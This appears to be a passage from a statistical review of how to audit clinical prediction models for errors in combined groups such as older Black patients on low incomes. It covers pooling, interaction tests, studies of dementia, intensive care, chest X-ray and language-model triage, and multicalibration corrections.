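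No published study seems to have applied MAIHDA to the errors of a clinical prediction model. The papers listed on the University of Bristol's *Intersectional MAIHDA* page cover subjects such as alcohol consumption, antidepressants, exam results and crime, but not prediction errors. There is no obvious technical obstacle. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* grouped UK Biobank volunteers by sex, ethnicity, age, and individual and neighbourhood deprivation, so MAIHDA has already handled old age, race and socioeconomic status together. An auditor would only have to change the outcome from obesity to a diagnosis or death that the model missed.

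### Testing whether errors exceed the sum of the parts

An auditor may also want to know whether a combined group's error is larger than the separate effects predict, since this affects where to look for the cause. Herlihy and colleagues use a goodness-of-fit test that compares a regression on indicators for, say, race and age with one that also includes their products. If the second fits the groups' rates better by more than chance would explain, there is evidence of an interaction. Both regressions must leave out the 32 full-combination features, because including them would make the fit perfect and leave nothing to test.

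The same procedure can check whether clinical facts explain a disparity. The table gives p-values from the diabetes sample. A value below 0.05 is conventionally treated as evidence that the added features help.

| Features added to the regression | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts alone | 0.001 | 0.093 |
| Race, age and sex alone | below 0.001 | 0.473 |
| Race, age and sex, on top of clinical facts | below 0.001 | 0.735 |

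The false positive rate differed between groups even after the regression included the clinical facts. For the false negative rate, no method did better than a single average for everyone, and the intervals in the diabetes sample were still wide and overlapping after pooling. The sample therefore remained in what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", where the data cannot reject the presumption that a model is fair.

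The diabetes analysis did not cross race with age either, so it cannot show whether their effects add up. Herlihy and colleagues tested this on semi-artificial data, with real patients but made-up model decisions. In one version, the model flagged about 5% of white patients aged 40 to 59 and 32% of everyone else, and the test correctly detected an interaction (p = 0.002). When the effects of race and age simply added up, the test found no interaction (p = 0.089). But when the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, the test falsely reported an interaction between race and age (p below 0.001). White patients aged 40 to 59 are also a large group, so the correct detection is little evidence that the test would find an interaction confined to a small one.

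Treating repeated records from the same person as independent can also create false interactions. Herlihy and colleagues analysed speech recognition errors in 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found an interaction between race and sex. When they averaged the clips for each speaker, adding the separate effects of race and sex was enough to explain the differences in errors. The same problem can arise in hospital data, since the 73,988 diabetes admissions came from 55,157 people.

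Many audits use a simpler rule and report an intersectional problem whenever a combined group does worse than each of its parts. If the FNR is 40% for Black patients on higher incomes and 42% for white patients on low incomes, any rate above 42% for Black patients on low incomes would count, including the 47% predicted by adding the two separate effects. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested a common form of this rule on 150 datasets they built so that attributes had separate effects but never interacted. The rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 pairs of attributes.

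Their alternative predicts each person's result from the separate effects and measures how far each group departs from the prediction. To see how large a departure chance can produce, they randomly flip the sign of each person's prediction error and repeat this 2,000 times. The flipping removes any interaction but keeps the separate effects. This test wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset and found 84% of the interactions that the researchers had planted.

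These datasets came from language models rating fictional Indian people on questionnaires, so the figures may not carry over to hospitals, but the results on rounded answers are probably more relevant. When the researchers rounded the scores to a few answer categories, their own test raised at least one flag in 20% of datasets without planted interactions, and MAIHDA did so in 97%. The rounding itself had created departures from additivity. A clinical model's threshold rounds predicted risk much more coarsely, to either flagged or not flagged. Patients may therefore face a super-additive FNR even if nothing in the model treats the combination specially. An auditor can check for this by running the same test on the predicted risks.

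### Getting more out of limited data

Semi-supervised auditing uses patients whose scores are known but whose outcomes are not, whereas pooling borrows information from other groups. Infairness, a method described in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026), uses the patients with known outcomes in each group to estimate how likely the outcome is at each score, taking account of other information such as age and insurance. It then fills in the likely outcomes for the remaining patients and calculates the error rates from the whole set.

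They applied this to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Doctors had checked the diagnosis for 872 patients, and another 28,766 had only a score. The variance of the estimated gap between white and non-white patients fell by at least 43.5%, and by about half across this audit and one of chest X-rays. A 43.5% reduction makes an interval about a quarter narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the variance.

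Infairness suits outcomes that someone has to look up or judge. It would not help with deaths, which the hospital already records for nearly everyone. But death is only a proxy for needing palliative care, so clinicians could review a random sample of charts for actual need and use Infairness to extend the result to other patients. Gao and Gronsbell compared only two racial groups, and the intervals became less reliable in a simulation with about 40 checked patients in the smaller group, which is more than most combined groups would have.

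A method that relies on a wrong assumption can do worse as the data grow. In one simulation, an older semi-supervised method assumed the wrong shape for the distribution of scores. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 checked patients, but less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Synthetic test data raise a similar concern. Van Breugel and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on real patients and use it to produce synthetic ones for the small groups. The generator's only information about older Black patients on low incomes comes from the real ones and from other groups, so this is a form of pooling in which the amount of shrinkage is hard to see. An auditor who expanded 20 deaths into 2,000 synthetic ones and treated them as real would report an interval of 38–42% instead of 22–61%.

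Results for single attributes sometimes limit what the rate for a combined group can be. Suppose a model missed 40 of 100 deaths among Black patients, and 90 of the 100 patients had low incomes. At most 10 of the missed deaths were among patients with higher incomes, so the model missed 30 to 40 of the 90, an FNR of 33% to 44%. If only 20 of the 100 had low incomes, the FNR for those 20 could be anything from 0% to 100%. Molina and Loiseau (2022) developed bounds and approximations based on single-attribute results. The simple bounds above are useful only when the combined group makes up most of a larger one, and they must be widened to allow for chance.

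### The objection that pooling hides harm

Pooling pulls the estimate for the worst-served group towards the average, most strongly when the group is small. Suppose a group has 20 deaths and a true FNR of 50%, the overall mean is 30%, and the group's own data get a weight of 0.25. The pooled estimate will average 35%. A hospital that investigates any group whose pooled FNR reaches 40% would not act until the model had missed 14 of the 20 deaths.

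In this example, pooling gives a more accurate estimate on average for any group whose true FNR is within about 14 points of the mean, and a less accurate one for groups further away. If the true rates follow a bell curve, only about one group in 40 is that far from the mean, but those are the groups for which the model works unusually badly or unusually well.

Evans and colleagues add that if the smallest groups all belong to one minority, the method will shrink that minority's estimates more than anyone else's. Leckie and colleagues also acknowledge that shrinkage assumes each group resembles the rest, which is in tension with the intersectional idea that people with particular combinations of characteristics have distinct experiences. They accept that researchers who care more about avoiding bias than about overall accuracy may prefer raw averages.

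One reply is that raw rates also mislead. A hospital that always focused on the group with the worst raw rate, which is often high by chance, could overlook a smaller but real disparity in a larger group.

Changing the target also weakens the objection. Leckie and colleagues give the example of a group of ten people whose true average is far below everyone else's. Shrinking towards the overall mean produced a larger error than the raw average, but shrinking towards the additive prediction produced a much smaller one. For Black patients on low incomes, the target would be the additive prediction of 47% instead of the hospital's average. This protects a group whose disadvantages add up, but not one with an additional problem of its own, because the method shrinks the super-additive part and so biases the estimates towards additivity.

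The most practical solution is to report the raw and pooled estimates together, along with the number of events. The table shows these for three groups, again assuming an overall mean of 30% and a between-group variance of 0.004. The last column is calculated by treating the remaining uncertainty about each group's true rate as a bell curve centered on the pooled estimate.

| Group | Deaths missed | Raw FNR (95% interval) | Pooled FNR (95% interval) | Chance that the true FNR is above 40% |
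|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 20 | 40% (22–61%) | 32.5% (22–43%) | 9% |
| B | 12 of 20 | 60% (39–78%) | 37.5% (27–48%) | 32% |
| C | 80 of 200 | 40% (33–47%) | 37.7% (32–44%) | 22% |

Groups B and C have almost the same pooled FNR, but the hospital knows a lot about C and very little about B. Raw rates would make A and C look identical. The pooled intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the overall mean and the between-group variance as known. Leckie and colleagues recommend fully Bayesian methods, which account for the uncertainty in both.

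The raw rate is the share of deaths the model missed, which was 12 of 20 in group B. The pooled rate predicts the share it will miss among the next patients from the same group. For a decision about those patients, the last column is more useful than either rate, because a hospital can choose to investigate when the chance of serious harm is one in three, without waiting until harm is more likely than not.

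## What have studies of combined groups found?

No published study seems to have tested a clinical prediction model on groups that combine old age, race and socioeconomic status. The nearest studies combine two of the three, or replace one with sex. Most of them report wider gaps between combined groups than between groups defined by one attribute. This is expected, because groups defined by one attribute pool the smaller combined groups and average out their differences. In most of these studies, the gaps are no wider than chance would make them, or the groups are too small to tell.

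### Dementia in older people, by poverty and sex

*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (Liu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing combined groups in old age. The study trained four kinds of model on five years of medical records to predict who would develop dementia in the following year. The smaller cohort had 3,041 people from a Mayo Clinic study of ageing, of whom 679 developed dementia and 95% were 75 or older. The larger cohort had 19,572 residents of the same Minnesota county, of whom 7,335 had dementia and about three quarters were 75 or older.

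The researchers split people by sex and socioeconomic status and compared balanced error rates (the average of the false negative and false positive rates). Guessing gives a balanced error rate of 50%. The table shows results for a random forest, one of the models, in the smaller cohort. "Poorer" means the lowest quarter of the HOUSES index, which scores a person's home, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

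| | Better-off | Poorer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 27% (22–32%) | 38% (26–49%) | 11 points |
| Women | 33% (26–39%) | 28% (18–38%) | −5 points |
| Both | 29% (25–34%) | 32% (24–39%) | 2 points |

The gap between poorer and better-off people was 2 points overall, which few auditors would worry about. Among men, however, the rate was 11 points higher for the poorer group, while among women it was lower for the poorer group. Better-off men had a rate of 26.9%. Adding 10.8 points for poverty and 5.8 for being a woman predicts 43.5% for poorer women, but their actual rate was 27.5%. If this pattern is real, the model serves poor men worst, and an audit by income alone would miss this.

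The other three models showed the same pattern, but they were tested on the same patients, so their agreement adds little evidence. The test set would have contained only about 44 poorer people with dementia, or roughly 20 of each sex. Judging from the published intervals, the men's gap was 16 points larger than the women's, with an interval of roughly −1 to 33, so the difference could be due to chance.

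Liu and colleagues mark almost every difference in their results as statistically significant, which is hard to believe. For example, they mark the difference between error rates of 44% (40–48%) for better-off men and 45% (12–67%) for poorer men as significant. They calculated the intervals from 1,000 resamples of the test data, and their t-tests probably treated these resamples as 1,000 separate measurements, which would make nearly any difference look significant.

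The results also depend on how poverty is measured. Only 12% of the 652 people classed as poorer by the HOUSES index lived in neighbourhoods that the national Area Deprivation Index (ADI) ranked as deprived. When the researchers used the national ADI instead, poorer women had higher error rates than better-off women in three of the four models. In the larger cohort, which had only ADI data, poorer women also did worse in nearly every model. Poorer women's apparent advantage may therefore come from the housing measure, from something particular to the smaller cohort or from chance.

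The cohorts included too few Black people to test for differences by race, with 6 among the 3,041 people in the smaller cohort and 203 among the 19,572 in the larger one. Nearly everyone in the study was old, but it does not show how errors change with age, because the researchers matched people without dementia to people with it by age and then compared groups only by sex and socioeconomic status.

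Some models prompt discussions with patients about their future treatment, known as *advance care planning*, and are similar to the palliative care example. Lu and colleagues audited several of these models in 2022, in primary care, cancer wards and general hospital medicine. According to Souligne and Subbian, they found significant disparities between combined demographic groups when they compared the models' output with clinicians' reports on patient mortality. However, doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live. If they do so more for some groups than for others, a disparity could come from the doctors' estimates rather than the models.

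### Deaths in intensive care, by ethnicity, sex and insurance

Al Noman and colleagues combine race with a measure closer to income. They divided 4,400 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital into 30 combined groups, many of them tiny. The results below come from a model they had partly retrained on equal numbers from each group. The table covers white and Black patients in groups with at least five deaths, but leaves out white patients on Medicaid, who had only 12 deaths.

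| Group | Deaths | Missed (FNR) | Survivors flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Medicare | 86 | 25 (29%) | 22% |
| White men, Medicare | 101 | 22 (22%) | 23% |
| White women, other insurance | 41 | 13 (32%) | 15% |
| White men, other insurance | 64 | 17 (27%) | 19% |
| Black women, Medicare | 18 | 1 (6%) | 12% |
| Black men, Medicare | 11 | 3 (27%) | 20% |
| Black women, other insurance | 5 | 3 (60%) | 19% |

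The researchers argue that results for single attributes hide real differences even in large groups, and give white patients as an example. The model missed 25% of white patients' deaths overall, but between 22% and 32% in the four large groups. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.6. If the model were equally likely to miss a death in all four groups, chance would still produce a spread at least this wide more than half the time.

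The evidence on false positives is stronger, because there are many more survivors than deaths. Among patients in the "other" ethnic category, the false positive rate ranged from 21% to 37% across four large groups, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.015. The rate differed by insurance, with the model flagging 35% of survivors on Medicare and 23% of those with other insurance. Most people on Medicare are over 65, so the likely cause is age, which the study did not include as an attribute.

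Medicare coverage is also a rough proxy for old age. The model missed 4 of the 29 deaths among Black patients on Medicare (14%, interval 5–31%) and 47 of the 187 among white patients on Medicare (25%). These results don't suggest that the model performed worse for older Black patients, but the interval is too wide to rule that out. The three groups of Black patients missing from the table, which include all Black patients on Medicaid, had seven deaths in total, and the model missed one.

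Al Noman and colleagues warn against treating insurance type as a direct measure of socioeconomic status. The study therefore examines combinations of race, sex and an imprecise measure of age, and it addresses poverty only through the Medicaid groups, which had the fewest deaths.

### Age crossed with sex and race

In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied underdiagnosis by AI models that read chest X-rays. According to *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024), the 2021 study reported that the models performed disproportionately worse for patients who belonged to several disadvantaged groups at once. Stanley and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion.

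Meissen and colleagues then looked for the effect in a different kind of model. An anomaly detector trains only on X-rays of healthy people and gives a high score to any image that looks unlike those. This suits rare diseases, for which hospitals have few examples, but the detector may treat healthy people from an unfamiliar group as abnormal. The researchers therefore measured performance with a variant of the AUROC they call the subgroup AUROC, which is the probability that a diseased patient from any group gets a higher score than a healthy patient from the group in question. A low value means more false alarms in that group.

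One study tested age, sex and race two at a time in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from about 65,000 patients in Boston. It counted patients up to 31 as young and those 61 and over as old, and left out everyone in between. Compared with young men, the subgroup AUROC was 0.042 lower for young women and 0.068 lower for old men. If the two effects added up, it would be 0.110 lower for old women, but it was about 0.153 lower. This is the clearest super-additive result in these studies.

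Several things weaken this result. The researchers trained each model ten times, which shows how much the result depends on the random starting point of training, but not how much it would change with different patients. The disease labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, which makes many mistakes, especially for the oldest patients. If it labelled some sick old women as healthy, the detector's correct alarms for them would be counted as false. Also, in two other X-ray collections, the detector worked better for old patients than for young ones when the training data contained equal numbers of each.

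Race made little difference in that experiment. Subgroup AUROC was about the same for White and Black patients overall, and slightly lower for Black patients in the paired groups. The researchers did not combine all three attributes at once and had no measure of income. A later chest X-ray study (Yang and colleagues, 2024) found marked biases in combined groups when models that process both images and text guessed patients' demographic characteristics. Souligne and Subbian report that radiologists doing the same task did not show these biases. Guessing someone's race or sex is a different task from finding disease, so the result is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

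Kolawole, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of age, race and sex in *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models*. They estimated the blood pressure of 2,315 intensive care patients with a light sensor that records the pulse, and defined 56 groups from six age bands, five racial categories and two genders. The groups average 41 patients but vary widely in size. The whole cohort has 40 patients aged 18 to 25 and 75 Asian patients, so one would expect only one Asian patient in that age band, too few to fill separate groups for men and women.

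Kolawole and colleagues used the groups mainly to keep the mix of patients similar across the parts of the training data, and their main results cover one attribute at a time. Average errors for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure readings, were 2.8 mmHg at ages 26 to 35 and 3.6 mmHg at ages 65 to 89. They were 2.8 mmHg for Hispanic patients and 3.8 mmHg for Black patients. All are within the 5 mmHg that the industry standard allows, and differences of 1 mmHg would rarely change a treatment decision. The paper's text describes errors as slightly lower for women, although its table shows them slightly higher. The study covers old age and race but not income, and offers little evidence about combinations.

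### What shuffled group labels can show

Fairlogue is the auditing toolkit used in the glaucoma study described earlier. Its developers applied it to two more models in Souligne and Subbian (2026), *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*. Both audits examine combinations of race and gender, but neither includes age bands or income. The data come from All of Us, an American research programme that recruits people medical studies often leave out.

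In the first audit, the models predict serious bleeding within 90 days of taking an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. Of the 12,850 participants, 667 had a bleed. The average age was 48, and 73% were women. False positive rates differed little between groups. False negative rates differed much more, with the largest differences between combined groups. But only 183 participants were Asian. If they had the same share of men and the same bleeding rate as the whole group, only two or three Asian men had a bleed, too few for a meaningful false negative rate.

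The model in the second audit predicts strokes within two years among people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The average age was 67, so this audit is more relevant to old age. The original developers had tuned the model to reduce differences in AUROC between groups and had set a separate threshold for each group. The test set had 2,383 people, of whom 353 had a stroke and 679 were Black.

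| Gap between groups | By race | By gender | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 2 points | 3 points | 9 points |
| False positive rate | 10 points | 1 point | 10 points |

Chance alone would produce a gap in missed strokes of about 9 points, or slightly more, between the highest and lowest of four groups with 353 strokes in total. The observed 9-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the earlier corrections overlooked a failure.

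Fairlogue tests for this by shuffling the group labels many times, as in the glaucoma study, and comparing the real gaps with the shuffled ones. The resulting "u-value" is roughly the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than 10 points, the tolerance used here. A u-value near 0 means the real gap is no larger than random grouping would produce, while one near 1 would mean a clear disparity.

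Random groups of the same sizes are as noisy as the real ones, so comparing against them is much fairer than comparing against a gap of zero. In the stroke audit, all the u-values were close to 0. In the bleeding audit, they were 0 for false positives, but for false negatives the average-gap measure gave values between 0.14 and 0.315, and the largest-gap measure gave higher values for every drug except sertraline. Souligne and Subbian conclude that most of the disparities were comparable to those from random grouping, but the result for missed bleeds seems better described as uncertain. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so the data neither establish nor exclude a disparity.

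A u-value near 0 does not show that a model is fair, for several reasons, the simplest being that the comparison tolerates differences between groups up to a set size. In the stroke audit, the false positive rate differed by 10 percentage points between Black and white participants. The audit included more than 2,000 people who had no stroke, so this gap is several times what chance would produce. The comparison did not flag it, partly because its tolerance was also 10 points. A hospital might reasonably regard a racial gap of that size as a problem, or as the result of a real difference in risk.

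The method also estimates error rates from people's recorded characteristics instead of counting the errors. This assumes that the record captures everything that links group membership to the outcome. Suppose 24 patients die in a group of poor patients with incomplete records, and the hospital's model fails to flag 12 of them, an FNR of 50%. A second model uses the same incomplete records to estimate who was likely to die. It predicts only 18 deaths, six of them among unflagged patients, so the estimated FNR is 33%. If the FNR is also 33% in every other group, the comparison shows no disparity. Incomplete records are one way poverty might distort predictions, so the method could miss the problem an auditor is looking for.

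Souligne and Subbian suggest that the gaps probably reflect differences in other illnesses, medication or social circumstances, and that the models may not encode discrimination directly. Whatever the cause, the model misses these patients, as it does when age explains the gap.

### Language models given the same patient with different descriptions

Experiments with language models avoid the shortage of patients in combined groups. A researcher gives the model a written emergency case, then changes only the description of the patient and asks for a decision again. The same 120 cases can therefore represent 120 Black patients on low incomes, 120 white patients on high incomes, and so on for every combined group. Because the illnesses are identical across groups, differences in health cannot explain a gap in the model's decisions. These models choose a level of urgency or a treatment rather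 than estimate a probability, so they are not strictly clinical prediction models, but they could end up making the same decisions.

In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient descriptions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients on high incomes. Clinical guidelines did not justify these differences. A poor patient might therefore be recommended urgent care more often but advanced scans less often.

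Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, cite that experiment as evidence that the effects of several identities can compound, but their own experiment changes one label at a time. They took 120 real emergency cases from Boston and described each patient as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or gave no race. Five openly available models rated the urgency of each case on the five-level scale that American emergency departments use. Each model worked alone and in teams of five copies of itself, which discussed the case under four different arrangements for who could read whose answers.

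When working alone, each model changed its rating by at least one level between the Black and white versions in 6% to 11% of cases, and usually rated the Black version as more urgent. Llama rated the Black version as more urgent in 99 of these cases and the white version as more urgent in 11. All 20 combinations of model and team arrangement rated Black versions as more urgent on average. The largest average difference was 0.069 of a level, equivalent to moving about seven in every hundred Black patients up by one level. The models' ordinary errors were much larger, as their ratings differed from the hospital's by 0.7 to 1 level on average.

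The difference appeared only when the researchers compared the results for the Black and white versions of the same case. The models were about equally accurate for both versions. The researchers also asked two of the models to explain their ratings, and none of the 1,983 explanations they collected from pairs with different results mentioned race. A hospital cannot make the same comparison with ordinary records, because they contain only one version of each patient.

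Wang and colleagues tested sex separately and found no difference in the final decisions. They did not combine race with sex, age or income, but call richer combinations a natural extension once the correct decision for each is known. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models for emergency triage, combines sex with race but does not include income or old age as an attribute. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese language models, covers sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, but not age. Income and insurance changed the models' answers more often than education did, and one model recommended transfer to another hospital more often for uninsured patients. The size of the biases varied with the task and the model.

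*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stricter test by researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center. Using records from two hospitals, they paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and had the model choose whom to see first. They then added one detail to the record of the patient who got worse and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

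Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift. A history of frequent emergency visits caused a harmful shift in every model and dataset, and reversed up to 9.4% of the choices. A psychiatric history reversed up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm than neutral wording for the same fact.

This suggests that poverty and race could affect a decision indirectly. In the spending algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had higher emergency costs than white patients with the same score. If poor or Black patients more often have "frequent visitor" in their notes, a model that ignores race and insurance would still move them down the queue more often. The experiment does not test this, because it added each detail separately and did not measure how common the details are in each group.

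For the same reason, all of these experiments can show only part of any combined bias. They hold the medical record fixed and change only the label, so they can detect a model that reacts to the words "Black" or "low income". They cannot detect bias from missing diagnoses, a badly chosen outcome or earlier illness, because these affect what is in the record. The two kinds of bias may partly offset each other, for example if a label makes a model treat Black patients as slightly more urgent while their records make them look healthier than they are.

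Old age is the hardest attribute to test this way because changing a patient's age should often change the decision. The same chest pain or fall carries a much greater risk at 85 than at 45, whereas race should not alter the right decision in most emergencies, so any difference between Black and white patients is suspect. Researchers could still test for a combined effect by using all eight combinations of age, race and income and checking whether race matters more at 85 than at 45, since the right decision at each age is the same for both races. None of these experiments reports such a test, although it needs no additional patients.

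### How close any study comes to all three

The table shows which attributes each study of patients compared, including two from earlier sections.

| Subject | Old age | Race | Socioeconomic status | Also crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Nearly everyone old, no comparison by age | No | Housing or neighbourhood | Sex |
| Death in intensive care (Al Noman and colleagues) | Only through Medicare | Yes | Only through insurance | Sex |
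| Chest X-rays | Yes | Yes | No | Sex, in pairs |
| Blood pressure | Yes | Yes | No | Sex |
| Bleeding, stroke and glaucoma surgery | No | Yes | No | Sex |
| COVID-19 transfers (Wastvedt and colleagues) | 55 and over | Yes | No | None |
| Disagreement between models in intensive care (Adu Bonsu) | Yes | Yes | No | Sex and diagnosis |

Every study has a gap in at least one column, partly because of where its data come from. The Minnesota researchers could link patients to a detailed measure of housing, but almost all of their patients were white. The Boston intensive care database has a better mix of races but little information about income beyond insurance type, which stops being informative at 65. Sex appears in nearly every row because it is the easiest attribute to add: hospitals record it for almost everyone, and it divides patients into two large groups.

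Combinations are also uncommon in the wider literature on bias in medical AI. *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity* (Norz, Beeck and Ammenwerth, 2026) found 22 relevant studies among 497 records, and seven of the 22 considered two or more dimensions of disadvantage. That share is higher than the table suggests, but the review looked for studies about patients' access, understanding and involvement in care, and excluded purely technical evaluations. Considering two dimensions also requires much less than reporting a model's error rate for people disadvantaged on both.

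## Can a model be corrected for combined groups?

Developers can correct a model for a combined group if they have enough patients from that group to measure the error. No published study seems to have done this for groups that combine old age, race and socioeconomic status. In the closest test, correcting models for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex produced modest gains. Other studies changed what goes into the model, with mixed results.

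### The multicalibration algorithm

In a multicalibrated model, predicted risks match observed ones at every level of score in every group on a list. The algorithm that enforces this leaves the model itself alone and adjusts its scores:

1. The developer lists the groups. Two values each of age, race and income give 26.
2. Within each group, the algorithm sorts patients into bands of predicted risk, such as 20–30%, and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who had the outcome.
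3. It skips any group below a minimum size.
4. Where it finds a gap larger than a set tolerance, it adds the gap to the score of every patient in that group and band.
5. It then checks all the groups again, because the same patients belong to several of them, and repeats the process until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose the hospital's mortality model gives 1,000 older patients a score of 24%, and 240 of them die. The model looks calibrated for older patients at this score. But 200 of the 1,000 are Black patients on low incomes, and 64 of those die, which is 32%. This 8-point gap exceeds the algorithm's tolerance of 1 point, so the algorithm adds 8 points to their scores. The table shows the next steps.

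| | Deaths | Score at first | After first adjustment | After second adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Black patients on low incomes | 64 of 200 (32%) | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| All other older patients | 176 of 800 (22%) | 24% | 24% | 22% |

The second adjustment is needed because the 800 other patients had masked the error. Once the first group's scores have moved to a higher band, the older patients still at 24% have an observed risk of 22%, so the algorithm lowers their scores by 2 points.

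The first adjustment also affects care. At the hospital's 30% threshold, the model flagged none of the 200 patients before the adjustment and flags all of them after it. Of those flagged, 64 die and 136 survive, so there are about 2.1 consultations with survivors for each death. This is just within the ratio the threshold implies, which is 7 survivors to 3 deaths, or about 2.3 to 1.

The adjustments must eventually stop because each one lowers the model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. The squared error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Each adjustment reduces the average by the share of patients adjusted multiplied by the square of the gap. If the hospital has 10,000 patients, the first adjustment covers 2% of them and corrects a gap of 0.08, so it lowers the error by 0.02 × 0.08² = 0.000128. Because every adjustment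 lowers the error, the correction rarely reduces overall accuracy, at least in the data the developer used.

With 64 deaths among 200 patients, the 95% interval for the true risk runs from 26% to 39%, so the right adjustment for new patients could be anything from 2 to 15 points. Measuring a risk of 32% with a standard error of 1 point would take about 2,200 patients in a single group and risk band. Setting a minimum size keeps the algorithm from fitting noise, but it also leaves errors in the smallest groups uncorrected.

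A developer could instead shrink each adjustment, as in partial pooling. If the groups' true gaps were typically about 5 points, the 200 patients' own data would get a weight of 0.70, and the algorithm would add 5.6 points instead of 8. The patients' score would then be 29.6%, just too low for a consultation, so the choice to shrink can determine whether a correction changes care.

### Emergency admissions in Boston

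Lett and colleagues tested the algorithm on models that predict, early in an emergency visit, whether the patient will be admitted. An early prediction lets a hospital look for a bed sooner, and Black patients tend to wait longer for a bed. The data covered 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department between 2011 and 2019, and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital in the summer of 2019.

They used multicalibration with a tolerance of 1 percentage point and the 0.1% minimum group size described earlier. They also tried a method that acts during training, searching for models with good overall accuracy and the lowest possible false negative rate (FNR) in the worst-served group. For each method, they compared no correction, correction for single attributes (race or ethnicity, and gender), and correction for every combination of them. They repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of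 the data, always testing on the half they had not used for training.

The table gives averages across the combined groups. Calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed risk.

| | No correction | Single attributes | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibration error, children | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
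| FNR, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Correcting for combined groups cut the calibration error by 22.3% for adults and 28.3% for children. It cut the false negative rate by 6.3% for children, from 10.8% to 10.2%, and by 11.3% or 11.9% for adults (the paper gives both figures). These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the model missed 1.7 fewer admissions in every 100 in the adult department.

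Correcting for combinations of attributes improved calibration, but correcting for single attributes achieved half of that improvement for adults and about four fifths of it for children. Using combinations removed a further 11.1% of the original calibration error for adults and 5.7% for children. This extra benefit is worth having because the groups take no effort to define, but most of the errors these models made were not specific to combinations.

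Overall accuracy hardly changed, with the AUROC staying within 0.01 of the uncorrected model's. Performance worsened only at the children's hospital, where the models trained for a low worst-group FNR raised more false alarms at very high thresholds.

The corrected models still fell short of fairness. Calibration error averaged 6.5 points for adults, against a target of 1. Half of the adult visits were used for training, so a group at the minimum size had about 80 training visits, and an admission rate measured on 80 visits is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Some of the remaining error is also noise in the test data, where small groups show a calibration error even if the model is perfect. The smallest group, American Indian or Alaska Native men, had an FNR of 21.8% after single-attribute correction and 20.6% (interval 14% to 27%) after combined correction, compared with 15.3% for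 white women after combined correction. The paper reports very small p-values for most of these improvements, but they compare 100 overlapping splits of the same records, which is much weaker evidence than 100 separate samples.

Hospital admission may also be a biased outcome. In the adult department, 39% of white patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. Much of this gap may reflect differences in age and illness. But if doctors admit Black patients less readily than equally sick white patients, a model that is perfectly calibrated to admissions in every combined group will reproduce that bias.

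The study did not correct for age or socioeconomic status, and Lett and colleagues stopped at three attributes because each new one shrinks the groups. In the adult data, splitting by gender, four age bands and two income levels would divide the 41,944 visits by Black patients into groups averaging more than 2,600. The 427 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients would average 27 per group, far below the minimum of 160. So a correction for older Black patients on low incomes looks feasible in a dataset of this size if it includes income.

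### Fixes that make the gaps wider

There are many other corrections, and *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit with twelve of them. Some change the training data, for example by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. Others change the training itself or adjust the scores and thresholds afterwards. The toolkit applies them singly and together to seven kinds of model, and measures the gap in error rates (equalised odds) between combined groups.

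The researchers first simulated datasets, each with one known type of bias. They then replicated a published stroke prediction study using the records of 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, and compared Black and white men and women.

| | One fix | Several fixes together |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data: average change in the gap | −1.8 points | −3.3 points |
| Real patients: average change in the gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
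| Real patients: attempts that narrowed the gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Real patients: average change in AUROC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

In the simulations, a fix designed for a particular bias usually reduced that bias. With real patient data, about three in four attempts failed to narrow the gap, and on average the gap grew. Using several fixes at once made the average result worse. This is probably because nobody knows which type of bias the real data contain, so a developer may correct for one that isn't there.

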